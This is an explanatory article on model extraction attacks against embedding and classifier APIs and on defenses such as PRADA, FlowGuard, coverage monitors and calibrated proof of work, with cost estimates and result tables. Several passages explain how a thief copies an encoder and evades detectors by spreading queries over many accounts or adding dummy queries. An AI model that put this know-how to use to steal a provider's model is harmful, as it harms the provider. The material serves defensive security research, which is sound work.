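# Active defenses for embedding services: coverage tracking, per-user transformations and proof of work

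## How an embedding service gives away its encoder

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, an image or some other input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. The model that produces the list is called an encoder. Several companies sell access to their encoders through an API, which lets a customer's program send inputs to the company's servers and get results back. The customer never receives the encoder itself, but every answer carries some information about it, and a customer who collects enough answers can train a model that behaves in much the same way. Active defenses are measures a provider takes while answering queries so that this copying fails or requires more resources.

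### What the customer buys

A typical embedding model, such as OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*, takes text and returns a vector, an ordered list of numbers. OpenAI lists search, clustering, recommendations, anomaly detection and classification as uses for embeddings. A sample output in Microsoft's *voyage-4 Embedding Model*, a catalogue page for a Voyage AI model, begins 0.00068755, 0.03410244, -0.02404458. Customers can choose to receive 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers per input. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* accepts images, audio and video as well as text and returns up to 3,072 numbers.

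A single one of these numbers usually means little, but together they give the position of a point. A vector of 2,048 numbers is a point in a 2,048-dimensional embedding space, where points that lie close together come from similar inputs. Suppose a shop wants to sort product photographs into categories. It sends a few thousand labeled photographs to the service, gets a point back for each, and trains a small classifier on the points. Sorting the photographs is the shop's downstream task, the job for which it wanted embeddings. The shop needs far fewer labels and far less computing power than training an image model from scratch would take, and it pays the provider for that saving.

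Training an encoder costs the provider more than copying it costs an attacker. Developers commonly train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. One variety, contrastive training, pulls together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image (cropped differently, say, or recolored) and pushes apart the embeddings of different images. This takes a great deal of data and computation. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of more than $1 million for training one large version of BERT, a text encoder from 2018.

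### Query, collect, train

Model extraction means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates the weakness in the interface the business depends on. Cloud providers typically charge per query and have to open the interface to customers, but anyone who can query a model can study its responses.

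Against an encoder the attack has three steps. The attacker sends the service a large collection of inputs, which need no labels. The attacker keeps the vector that comes back for each one. Then the attacker trains a new encoder until it produces, for the same inputs, vectors close to the ones on file. Write $f$ for the provider's encoder and $g$ for the stolen copy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The simplest version of the third step chooses $\theta$ to minimize the average squared distance

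$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g(x_i;\theta) - f(x_i) \rVert^2$$

over the $N$ inputs $x_i$ that the attacker sent. This is ordinary regression with the provider's answers as targets.

Dziedzic and colleagues compared this objective with several others. One of them, a contrastive objective called InfoNCE, rewards the copy for placing its vector for an image nearer to the provider's vector for that image than to the provider's vectors for other images. They also tried a more elaborate attack that first rebuilt a component that developers normally discard after training. It gained little. With the objective that suited direct matching best, its copy scored 59.9% on a standard image task, against 76.9% for direct matching. So a thief can copy the encoder from the vectors the service returns, without knowing how the provider trained it.

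### How good the copies were

Those percentages come from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the outputs of a frozen encoder. Because the classifier is simple, its accuracy mostly reflects how well the encoder organizes the inputs. Running the same probe on the provider's encoder and the stolen copy shows how much of the original's usefulness the copy retains.

Dziedzic and colleagues' largest target was a publicly available image encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers and was trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. It had no defense. The table shows the probe accuracy, in percent, of the original and of copies they trained with InfoNCE, using ImageNet training photographs as queries. The five downstream tasks are to classify small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR10) or 100 classes (CIFAR100), somewhat larger photographs into 10 classes (STL10), house numbers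 (SVHN) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.33 | 71.45 | 94.9 | 79.39 | 91.9 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

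With 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the number of images used to train the original, the copy came within 2 points of it on clothing but stayed more than 14 points behind on CIFAR100. The paper's introduction cites the clothing result, which is the most flattering to the attack. Even the copy made with 50,000 queries reached 88.5% on clothing, so that task hardly separates a good encoder from a mediocre one. CIFAR100 is probably the better test, and by that measure the theft was substantial but incomplete. The house-number column falls to 48.3% and then jumps to 71.5%, which suggests that individual entries can be off by a good deal and only the overall trend deserves much trust.

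Smaller encoders took fewer queries to copy. For one trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, 9,000 queries produced a copy that scored 76.9% on CIFAR10, compared with 79.0% for the original. The queries came from the CIFAR10 test set, which may have helped the copy on that task. On STL10, which doesn't have this problem, the gap was even smaller, with the copy scoring 67.1% and the original 67.9%.

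The attacker doesn't need the provider's data either. For the ImageNet encoder, 50,000 queries with test photographs, which the original had not trained on, worked about as well as 50,000 with training photographs (64.0% against 65.2% on CIFAR10). Badly matched queries also worked, though the copy was somewhat worse. When the attacker sent pictures of house numbers to the encoder trained on CIFAR10, which consists of animals and vehicles, the copy's CIFAR10 accuracy rose from 35.7% with 500 queries to 59.3% with 10,000 and 69.3% with 20,000. Another 30,000 queries added only 2.5 points.

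### Why a vector gives away more than a label

Earlier work on model extraction mostly dealt with classifiers, which return a label or a short list of scores. A label from a set of 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$), while a vector of 2,048 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. This ratio of 6,500 to 1 greatly overstates the difference in information, because the numbers in an embedding depend on one another and their last digits hardly matter, but the difference is still large. A classifier returns the same label for every photograph of a cat, whereas an encoder returns a different point for each cat, and the points show which cats look alike and which look almost like foxes. Each vector also gives the copy 2,048 target values to match in training, instead of the single target a label provides.

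A second reason is that the vector is the output a thief wants from a general-purpose encoder, whereas a label comes from a final layer that discards most of the information in the vector.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the idea on the CIFAR10 encoder, which returns 512 numbers. They stole it from its embeddings. For comparison, they put a classification layer on the same encoder, stole the resulting classifier from its labels, then removed the copy's last layer and ran the usual linear probe. On CIFAR10, the copy from embeddings scored 75.5% and the copy from labels 66.9%. On STL10, which has nearly the same classes, the scores were 64.6% and 56.0%. On house numbers, they were 69.6% and 38.1%. The labels covered animals and vehicles, and the copy trained on them was of little use for house numbers, while the copy trained on embeddings carried over to this task even though it was unrelated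 to the queries. The test used one small encoder and one kind of training, so the sizes of the gaps may not transfer to other systems, but their direction is consistent with the argument.

### What 100,000 queries cost

The obvious limit on all this is cost. Providers charge for text by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. At 500 tokens per query, roughly a long paragraph or two, 100,000 queries come to 50 million tokens. The table applies the 2026 list prices from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI's *Pricing* to that amount and, for companies that embed images, to 100,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels.

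| Provider and model | List price | 100,000 texts | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 per million tokens | $6.50 | not offered |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 per million tokens | $1.00 | not offered |
| Google, Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.20 per million tokens; $0.00012 per image | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Voyage AI, voyage-4-large (text) and voyage-multimodal-3.5 (images) | $0.12 per million tokens; $0.00003 per small image | $6.00 | $3.00 |

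The actual cost can be lower than these sums. Google halves its price for queries that can wait for batch processing. Voyage AI gives every account its first 200 million text tokens and 150 billion pixels free, enough to do either job in the table several times.

Rate limits do little more to prevent someone from copying the encoder. OpenAI's free tier allows 2,000 requests a day for its larger embedding model, so 100,000 single-text requests would take 50 days. The first paid tier allows a million tokens a minute, and the same job would take 50 minutes.

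Copying Gemini Embedding 2 may cost more than $10. The 2022 experiments attacked encoders that are small by current standards, and they don't show how many queries a current commercial encoder would require. The thief also has to pay for training the copy. But even if the attack took 100 times as many queries, embedding 10 million texts of 500 tokens would cost $650 at OpenAI's price for the larger model and $1,000 at Google's. Those fees won't deter anyone who would otherwise have to spend millions. A provider can't easily raise the price enough to deter them, because honest customers with large document collections also send millions of queries.

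### Defending while the queries arrive

If the price does not protect the encoder, something else has to. Dziedzic and colleagues thought the most promising candidates were reactive methods, such as watermarks, which help an owner prove afterwards that a suspect model is a copy. The trouble is that an owner can only test a model that has come to light, and a thief who uses the copy privately may never show it to anyone. An active defense acts earlier, while the provider is answering queries. (The term varies. Dziedzic and colleagues keep "active" for defenses that alter the answers and call proof of work "proactive"; the wider sense takes in both.)

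Every active defense can harm honest customers, by making their answers worse, slower or more expensive, or miss the attacker, who then trains on answers as good as before. Adding the same noise to everyone's embeddings, for example, may harm honest customers and still not stop the attacker. A provider that tries to single out the attacker usually has to accept more of one failure to reduce the other. Dziedzic and colleagues measured this trade-off for a detector that looks for altered versions of the same image among a user's queries, a pattern some extraction attacks produce. At a strict setting, the detector wrongly matched 4.7% of unrelated queries and missed 53.1% of related ones. At a looser setting, it missed only 19.3%, but false matches rose to 27.7%. The trade-off is especially difficult for embedding services, because the provider does not know its customers' downstream tasks and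 almost any input could be legitimate.

Three active defenses address the problem in different ways. With coverage tracking, the provider estimates what fraction of the embedding space an account's answers have reached, and gives worse answers to accounts that have covered too much of it. Per-user transformations give each account its own secretly altered version of the embedding space. Proof of work requires the user to solve a puzzle before the provider releases an answer, and the puzzle takes much more computation to solve than to check.

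A defense can also be stateless or stateful. A stateless defense judges each query alone, while a stateful one judges it against a record of the account's past queries. Extraction works with ordinary photographs, so a single query from a thief may look exactly like one from the shop with its product pictures. The difference, if any, shows up only over thousands of queries, which is a reason to keep a record.

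But the record covers a single account, and one person can open many. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many accounts that appear to belong to different people. John Douceur argued in 2002 that a network cannot rule this out without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. A thief whose 100,000 queries might stand out in one account can instead send 1,000 from each of a hundred accounts, which look like small customers, and pool the answers afterwards. Dziedzic and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their detector, because once the altered versions of an image arrive from different accounts, the provider has to compare embeddings across many accounts to find which belong together.

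## Detecting theft by watching each account's queries

Coverage tracking grew out of earlier work on defending classifiers. From 2017 on, several groups built detectors that record each account's queries and raise an alarm when they look like an extraction attack. The detectors worked well against the attacks of the time, which mostly sent artificial inputs from a single account. They are much worse at detecting attacks that use real photographs or spread queries across several accounts.

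### A monitor for decision trees

In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor that reports to a model's owner how much of the model each customer could already reconstruct. (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service.) The models were decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of tests to an input's features, such as whether a person's income is above a certain amount. Each series of results leads to a leaf, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same class. When the features are numbers, each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible inputs.

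To measure coverage, the monitor looks at the queries from one account that landed in a given leaf and stores the smallest and largest value of each feature. These limits mark out a smaller box inside the leaf. If the leaf is 10 units wide on each of two features, and the queries span 5 units on one and 8 on the other, the customer has covered 40 of its 100 square units. The monitor then combines the boxes into a single score:

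$$\text{extraction status} = \sum_i p_i \, \frac{\sum_{l \in C_i} v_l}{V_i}$$

$v_l$ is the volume of the customer's box in leaf $l$, $C_i$ is the set of leaves in class $i$, $V_i$ is their total volume, and $p_i$ is the share of the training data in that class. The monitor warns the owner when the score passes a threshold.

The volume of a box is a reasonable measure of coverage for a decision tree, because someone who knows two opposite corners of a leaf knows the answer everywhere between them. It doesn't work well for inputs with many features. A customer whose queries span 90% of the range on every feature has covered 81% of the box if there are two features, 35% if there are ten and 0.003% if there are a hundred. A small photograph from CIFAR10 has 3,072 features.

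The second measure in the paper puts the monitor in the thief's place. The monitor trains its own tree $T_u$ on the customer's queries and answers, then checks how well that tree sorts a validation set $S$ supplied by the owner. The check uses entropy, written $H$, which is high when a set mixes many classes and zero when it contains only one. A tree's information gain is the amount by which it reduces the entropy:

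$$IG(S,T) = H(S) - \sum_{l} \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\, H(S_l)$$

where $S_l$ is the part of $S$ that ends up in leaf $l$. Dividing the gain of $T_u$ by the gain of the owner's tree gives the customer's progress as a percentage. Kesarwani and colleagues tried both measures on trees hosted by BigML, a company that sells such a service. The coverage score followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy more closely. The information-gain score ran ahead of the attacker in the early stages of one attack, because the monitor learned more from the queries than the attacker did.

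The monitor can also score a group of accounts as if they were one customer. Checking every possible group is impractical, since 100 accounts contain more than 75 million groups of five. The monitor instead starts with the highest-scoring account and repeatedly adds the account that would raise the joint score most, until the group is complete. Choosing five out of 100 accounts this way takes 490 evaluations. In one test, ten accounts attacked the same tree at once. After each had made 1,000 queries, the highest-scoring account had a score of 28%, the best three together had 51% and the best five had 69%.

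All ten accounts in that test belonged to attackers, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would pick out five colluders among honest customers. Five large, unrelated customers might easily know 69% of a model between them. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection to the single-account score in *PRADA*. They pointed out that Kesarwani and colleagues had not measured false alarms, and that there might be many, since an honest customer can have good reasons to explore a large part of the input space.

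### PRADA and the spacing of queries

Juuti and colleagues looked at how an account's queries relate to one another instead of how much they cover. In the attacks they considered, the thief has only a few real pictures and makes more by altering them in steps of a chosen size. The distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the team assumed that the distances between an honest customer's queries would too. They expected the distances between artificial queries to cluster around a few values instead.

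PRADA works as follows.

1. When a query arrives, the classifier assigns it a class. PRADA finds the closest stored query from the same account and class and measures the distance to it. For images this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the pixel values.
2. It adds the distance to a list. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if the distance is large enough compared with those between the queries already stored.
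3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and runs the Shapiro-Wilk test on the rest.
4. If the result falls below a threshold $\delta$, PRADA raises the alarm.

The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how well a set of numbers fits a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{(a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n)^2}{(d_1 - m)^2 + (d_2 - m)^2 + \dots + (d_n - m)^2}$$

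Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the distances from smallest to largest, $m$ is their mean, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are constants derived from the normal distribution. $W$ lies between 0 and 1, and low values mean a poor fit. After an alarm, the provider can block the account or give it wrong answers. Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the second or third most likely class, which might lead the thief to draw the boundaries between classes in the wrong places.

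On a classifier for handwritten digits, PRADA produced no false alarms with a threshold of $\delta = 0.96$. It needed 120 and 130 queries to catch two attacks that altered real images, and 5,560 to catch one that began with random inputs. Detection was harder on German traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks, because that attack's large steps happened to match the natural spacing of the signs. At 0.94, PRADA caught this attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms about a simulated self-driving car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. The paper's abstract claims detection of all prior attacks with no false positives, which is accurate only because the missed attack was a new one that Juuti and colleagues had devised.

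The false-alarm rates also understate how often an honest customer sets off an alarm, because they are measured per block of queries. Juuti and colleagues split each customer's 6,000 queries into 120 blocks and reported the share of blocks with at least one alarm. With traffic signs and a threshold of 0.90, the rate was 0.6%, or about 0.7 blocks with a false alarm per customer.

The two attacks on the digit classifier that PRADA caught early began with 100 real images and then switched to altered ones. PRADA raised the alarm within 30 queries of the switch. On traffic signs, where the attacks began with 430 real images, the quickest alarms also came soon after the switch. PRADA was detecting artificial queries, so it would have little to detect if a thief had enough real images to do without artificial queries.

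Juuti and colleagues described two other ways around PRADA. A thief who knew the test could hide the attack among dummy queries that restore the bell curve. They estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for every attack query. The thief could also spread the queries over enough accounts to keep each one at 100 distances or fewer, because PRADA only tests accounts with more than 100.

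*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) continued this line of work with a similarity encoder, a separate model trained to recognize similar queries. An altered picture can differ from the original in many pixels and still show the same thing, and a trained encoder can detect that resemblance better than a pixel distance can. With any detector of this kind, the number of accounts a thief needs depends on how many queries each account can send before an alarm. If a provider closed every account after 120 queries, the point at which PRADA caught the quickest of the digit attacks, a thief who wanted 100,000 answers would need 834 accounts, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

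### Why encoders are harder to watch

These detectors can miss theft that uses real images, even when the target is a classifier. *D-ADD* (2025) compared PRADA's distances for honest customers with those for a thief who queried a CIFAR10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR100, a dataset with different classes. PRADA was insensitive to this kind of theft. The thief hasn't altered the photographs in steps, so the distances between them need not look artificial.

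Dziedzic and colleagues gave this as one reason why detectors of this type do poorly with encoders, since an attacker can copy an encoder using only natural data. Their simplest attack also does not need altered copies of the same image, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would find none. Their other reason was that an encoder's customers can legitimately send a very wide range of inputs. The owner of a digit classifier can collect some honest queries, see how they are spaced and set the threshold accordingly. The owner of an encoder would have to do this for furniture shops, hospitals and wildlife researchers, without knowing who will sign up next. Traffic signs alone varied enough that one threshold was unsuitable for some honest customers.

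PRADA compares queries within a class, and the decision-tree monitor measures coverage leaf by leaf, but an encoder returns neither classes nor leaves. A provider that wants to measure coverage has to find a way to divide the embedding space.

### The same queries from one account and from a hundred

A provider can respond to a Sybil attack by comparing accounts with each other or by ignoring accounts. *FDINet* (2023) takes the first approach. It measures how far the features that a classifier computes from a query deviate from those of the classifier's training data. A detector trained on these measurements can raise an alarm after 50 queries. *FDINet* also looks for accounts whose queries deviate in similar ways, since these may belong to the same attacker. In its own tests, it reached 100% accuracy against two attacks.

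Some detectors ignore accounts and judge each query alone. *SAME* (2023), for example, hides part of an image and has a network fill in the gap. The network was trained on the protected classifier's training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image came from somewhere else. Such a detector needn't store anything about customers, whereas PRADA's record for one customer with 6,000 traffic-sign queries took up about 30 megabytes, which would come to 30 terabytes for a million such customers. Splitting an attack across more accounts also makes no difference to detection.

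Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, tested this last point directly. Their filter estimates how probable each query is, given the data that legitimate users send. It does this with a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic inputs through a gradual, continuous movement. When a query $x$ arrives, FlowGuard runs the movement backward to find the noise $z_0$ from which the query would have come, and computes

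$$\log p(x) = \log q(z_0) - \int_0^1 (\nabla \cdot u)(z_t, t)\, dt$$

Here $q$ is the probability density of the noise, $z_t$ is the point reached at time $t$, and $u$ is the learned velocity of the movement. The integral adds up the divergence of $u$, which measures how much the movement stretches or compresses the space. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result is too low.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the defenses on a CIFAR10 classifier with 85% accuracy. They ran two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, which generate their queries from noise, without real images. Each attack sent 200 queries, first from one account and then spread over 100 accounts. Another 200 queries came from legitimate data. The table shows the percentage of attack queries each defense detected and the percentage of legitimate queries it wrongly flagged.

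| Defense | Attack | Detected, 1 account | False alarms, 1 account | Detected, 100 accounts | False alarms, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | MAZE | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PRADA | DisGUIDE | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FDINet | MAZE | 54.5 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| FDINet | DisGUIDE | 100.0 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 53.0 |
| FlowGuard | MAZE | 96.5 | 17.0 | 96.5 | 17.0 |
| FlowGuard | DisGUIDE | 100.0 | 17.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |

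PRADA's detection was certain to collapse when 200 queries were spread over 100 accounts, because each account then sends two on average, too few for any test to reveal much about their spacing. (The version tested here must have started checking before the original's threshold of 100 queries, since it flagged 168 of MAZE's 200 queries from the single account.) FlowGuard's results stayed the same because its calculation doesn't use the account.

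Spreading the queries across accounts made little difference to FDINet, but it flagged more than half of the legitimate queries in every condition. Against MAZE, it did no better than chance even with a single account. Its accuracy was far below what *FDINet* reported, and the test by Schwarzer and colleagues is too small to show whether the attack, the settings or something else caused the gap.

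FlowGuard's 17% false-alarm rate would be hard to accept in a commercial service. Suppose one query in 100 comes from a thief. Out of 10,000 queries, FlowGuard would block about 97 of the thief's 100, along with 1,683 of the 9,900 from honest customers, so about 95% of the blocked queries would be honest. A more lenient threshold could reduce the false alarms. For DisGUIDE, the scores of attack queries and honest queries hardly overlapped, so this change should let few additional attack queries through. For MAZE, a randomly chosen attack query scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 92% of the time, so lowering the false-alarm rate would probably let more of the attack through.

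The experiment also differed considerably from an embedding service. Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for systems that detect intruders in power grids' computer networks, but tested it on photographs. They ran each condition once. The classifier returned only labels, never embeddings, and 200 queries are too few to steal much, so the test measured detection but not whether the theft would have failed. All the attack queries were synthetic, and Schwarzer and colleagues limit their claims to such attacks.

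### Could a filter catch ordinary data?

For a general-purpose encoder, the answer is probably no. Let $P$ be the distribution of a thief's queries and $Q$ the distribution of honest customers' queries. Any rule that looks at one query at a time obeys

$$\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{thief}) - \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{customer}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. If the thief sends the same kinds of pictures as everyone else, the distance is zero, and the rule flags thief and customers equally often. At FlowGuard's rate the thief would lose 17 queries in every 100 and could make up for it by sending about 120,500 queries instead of 100,000. For text at OpenAI's price for its larger model, that would add at most $1.33 to the bill.

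Results with real images support the same conclusion. 张 (2023), in *深度神经网络模型窃取检测*, a set of slides on detecting model theft, describes a filter that learned to separate a classifier's normal inputs from the public images a thief might send. The filter was generally more than 90% accurate, but only about 60% for a classifier trained on Caltech, whose photographs resemble the public images. 张 notes that the filter had an unrealistic advantage because it had trained on the same public collection that the simulated thief then used. 张 also notes that an attack becomes less efficient when its queries look very different from normal data, which helps the defender.

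Encoders are less safe in that respect, since Dziedzic and colleagues made a usable copy of their CIFAR10 encoder by querying it only with images of house numbers. A filter like FlowGuard might not flag those images. Schwarzer and colleagues mention that generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to inputs from outside their training data than to the training data itself, as can happen with house numbers when a model is trained on CIFAR10.

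A filter of this kind could even favor the thief. Dziedzic and colleagues got their best copies of the ImageNet encoder by querying it with ImageNet photographs. A filter trained on the encoder's own training data would rate those queries as the most ordinary of all, but might rate a shop's pictures of shoes on a white background as unusual.

Filters make more sense where real data is hard to get. Few outsiders have recordings of the traffic inside a power company's network, so a thief may have to invent queries, which FlowGuard has a chance of catching. But anyone can download a million photographs or paragraphs of text, so a stateless defense for an embedding service may do better to treat all users alike, for instance by making everyone solve a small computational puzzle for each answer.

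## Calibrated proof of work: charging a puzzle for each answer

A puzzle that takes every customer equally long slows honest customers as much as thieves. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for protecting classifiers that is meant to give thieves harder puzzles than honest customers. It estimates how much an account's queries reveal about the classifier's training data, compares the total with what an honest customer's queries would reveal, and sets harder puzzles as the difference grows. The answers stay exact, so honest customers lose some time but no accuracy. In tests, the system greatly slowed attackers who sent pictures unlike the training data but hardly slowed one who sent similar pictures.

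### The puzzle

The puzzle comes from Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 to limit the abuse of free services such as email. It relies on a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a fixed-length string of bits. The same input always gives the same bits, but changing one character gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a faster way to find an input whose hash has a particular form than trying one input after another.

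The server sends the user a challenge string and a number $k$. The user has to find a suffix to add to the challenge so that the hash of the combined string begins with $k$ zero bits. Each bit is zero half the time, so a suffix works with probability $1/2^k$, and the user needs $2^k$ attempts on average. Suppose the challenge is K7Q2 and $k$ is 4. The user tries K7Q20, K7Q21, K7Q22 and so on, and about one in 16 of these strings has a hash that begins with 0000. If K7Q213 is the first string that works, the user sends back 13, and the server computes a single hash to check it.

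The server computes only one hash, however hard the puzzle is. On a computer that tries a million suffixes per second, $k = 20$ takes about a second on average, $k = 24$ about 17 seconds and $k = 30$ about 18 minutes. The time for any one puzzle varies a lot, with about 5% of searches taking more than three times the average, but this evens out over hundreds of puzzles.

Dziedzic and colleagues started from software that set a puzzle's difficulty by counting zeros in hexadecimal notation. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so one more zero made the puzzle 16 times as hard. A puzzle with five zeros usually took less than a second, while one with seven could take 511 seconds. The researchers counted single bits instead, so each additional zero bit only doubles the work and the server can set the average wait to within a factor of about 1.4.

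In their system, the server chooses the challenge after the query arrives. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, explains that this prevents users from solving puzzles in advance. This timing also lets the server choose a different $k$ for each account.

### Measuring what an answer reveals

To choose $k$, the server needs some measure of what an account has learned. Dziedzic and colleagues took theirs from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output can reveal about any one training example. A randomized procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

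$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $R$ of possible outputs. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the example, so it reveals very little about it.

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) measures this for each query. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Dziedzic and colleagues adopted. The owner divides the training data into separate parts and trains a classifier, called a teacher, on each part. When a query arrives, every teacher votes for a class. The procedure then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each class's vote count and picks the class with the highest noisy count.

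Any one training example belongs to a single teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If nearly all the teachers agree, that vote makes no difference and the answer reveals almost nothing about the example. If the vote is close, one example might decide the outcome. PATE therefore bases the privacy cost of an answer on the chance that the noise changes the winner, which is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \mathrm{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

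Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the class with the most votes, and erfc is a function that falls very quickly toward zero as its input grows. With 250 teachers and $\sigma = 10$, the chance is about $10^{-59}$ if 240 teachers vote for "3" and 10 for "8". If the vote is 110 to 100, with the other 40 votes spread evenly over the remaining eight digits, the chance is 24%.

Dziedzic and colleagues use the teachers only to measure how much information each query reveals. The customer gets the original classifier's answer, without noise. For each account, the server stores only a running total of these measurements, whereas PRADA has to store past queries.

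The totals in their experiments run into the thousands, which is far too large to guarantee privacy (Papernot and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ below 1). Here the totals only serve to compare one account with another.

### From privacy cost to waiting time

The server fits a line to data from honest users, which gives the total privacy cost it should expect after any number of queries. Let $x$ be the absolute difference between an account's actual total and the expected one. The waiting time is then

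$$f(x) = a^x$$

with $a = 1.0075$ in the experiments. Dziedzic and colleagues chose this value to keep an honest user's total time below twice what it would otherwise be. A second fit converts the waiting time into a number of zero bits, and the server sends a puzzle of that difficulty for each batch of queries.

With this value of $a$, the wait doubles every 93 points. If $f$ is in seconds, an account that is 100 points off waits about 2 seconds, one 500 points off waits 42 seconds, and one 1,000 points off waits 29 minutes. Because $x$ is an absolute difference, an account that reveals less than expected also waits longer. This happened to an attack on a classifier for handwritten digits. The attack's total was 2,422 and the honest user's was 2,576, but with puzzles the attack took 91.1 seconds and the honest user took 83.9.

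But the formula does not fully account for the reported times. Another attack on the same classifier ended 2,725 points above the honest total. The formula gives about 700 million for this difference, or 22 years if the unit is seconds, but the whole attack took less than six hours. The experiments probably capped the difficulty of the puzzles or scaled the difference down, and the size of the reported slowdowns depends on that choice.

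### What the attackers paid

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the system on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR10). The simulated honest user sent random pictures from the same collection as the training data. The table compares this user with three attacks. Knockoff sends photographs from a different collection, DataFree generates its own pictures, and MixMatch uses the same collection as the honest user. The last column shows how well a copy trained on the answers did at the classifier's task.

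| Classifier | Account | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Ratio | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest user | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 1.14 | 98.4 |
| MNIST | MixMatch | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 1.14 | 99.5 |
| MNIST | Knockoff | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 289 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | DataFree | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 19 | 95.2 |
| SVHN | Honest user | 24,000 | 833.3 | 859.4 | 1.03 | 95.6 |
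| SVHN | MixMatch | 8,000 | 277.8 | 286.3 | 1.03 | 97.2 |
| SVHN | Knockoff | 24,000 | 833.3 | 33,413 | 40 | 92.5 |
| SVHN | DataFree | 2 million | 68,355 | 330,769 | 4.8 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR10 | Honest user | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 1.23 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163 | 1.24 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff | 9,000 | 148.3 | 23,921 | 161 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff | 30,000 | 494.4 | 86,185 | 174 | 87.8 |
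| CIFAR10 | DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 9.2 | 87.2 |

On MNIST, the puzzles added 10 seconds for the honest user and almost six hours for the Knockoff attack, though both sent 10,000 queries. Only 8 of the 20 attack runs the paper reports show an increase of more than 100 times, so its statement that most attackers face such an increase is too strong. All 8 runs used photographs from another collection, and none were on SVHN.

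Even where the ratios are large, the amount of computing is modest. The longer Knockoff attack on CIFAR10 took 24 hours. If a rented processor core costs five cents an hour, that attack would cost $1.20. DataFree's 34 days on CIFAR10 would cost about $41, and a thief could shorten the wait by solving puzzles on several machines at once.

The honest user's slowdown also depends on the baseline. In a separate timing test, the CIFAR10 classifier took 0.249 seconds to answer 64 queries, or 1.031 seconds when the server also computed their privacy cost. At the slower rate, 9,000 queries take 145 seconds, close to the 148.3 seconds in the table, so the times "without puzzles" seem to include the teachers' votes. The classifier alone would need about 35 seconds, which means the defense as a whole makes the honest user wait about 5.2 times as long. The same calculation gives 2.5 times for MNIST and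 9.2 for SVHN. The attackers' ratios would rise too. A provider could run the teachers in parallel to reduce the delay but would still have to pay for the computation.

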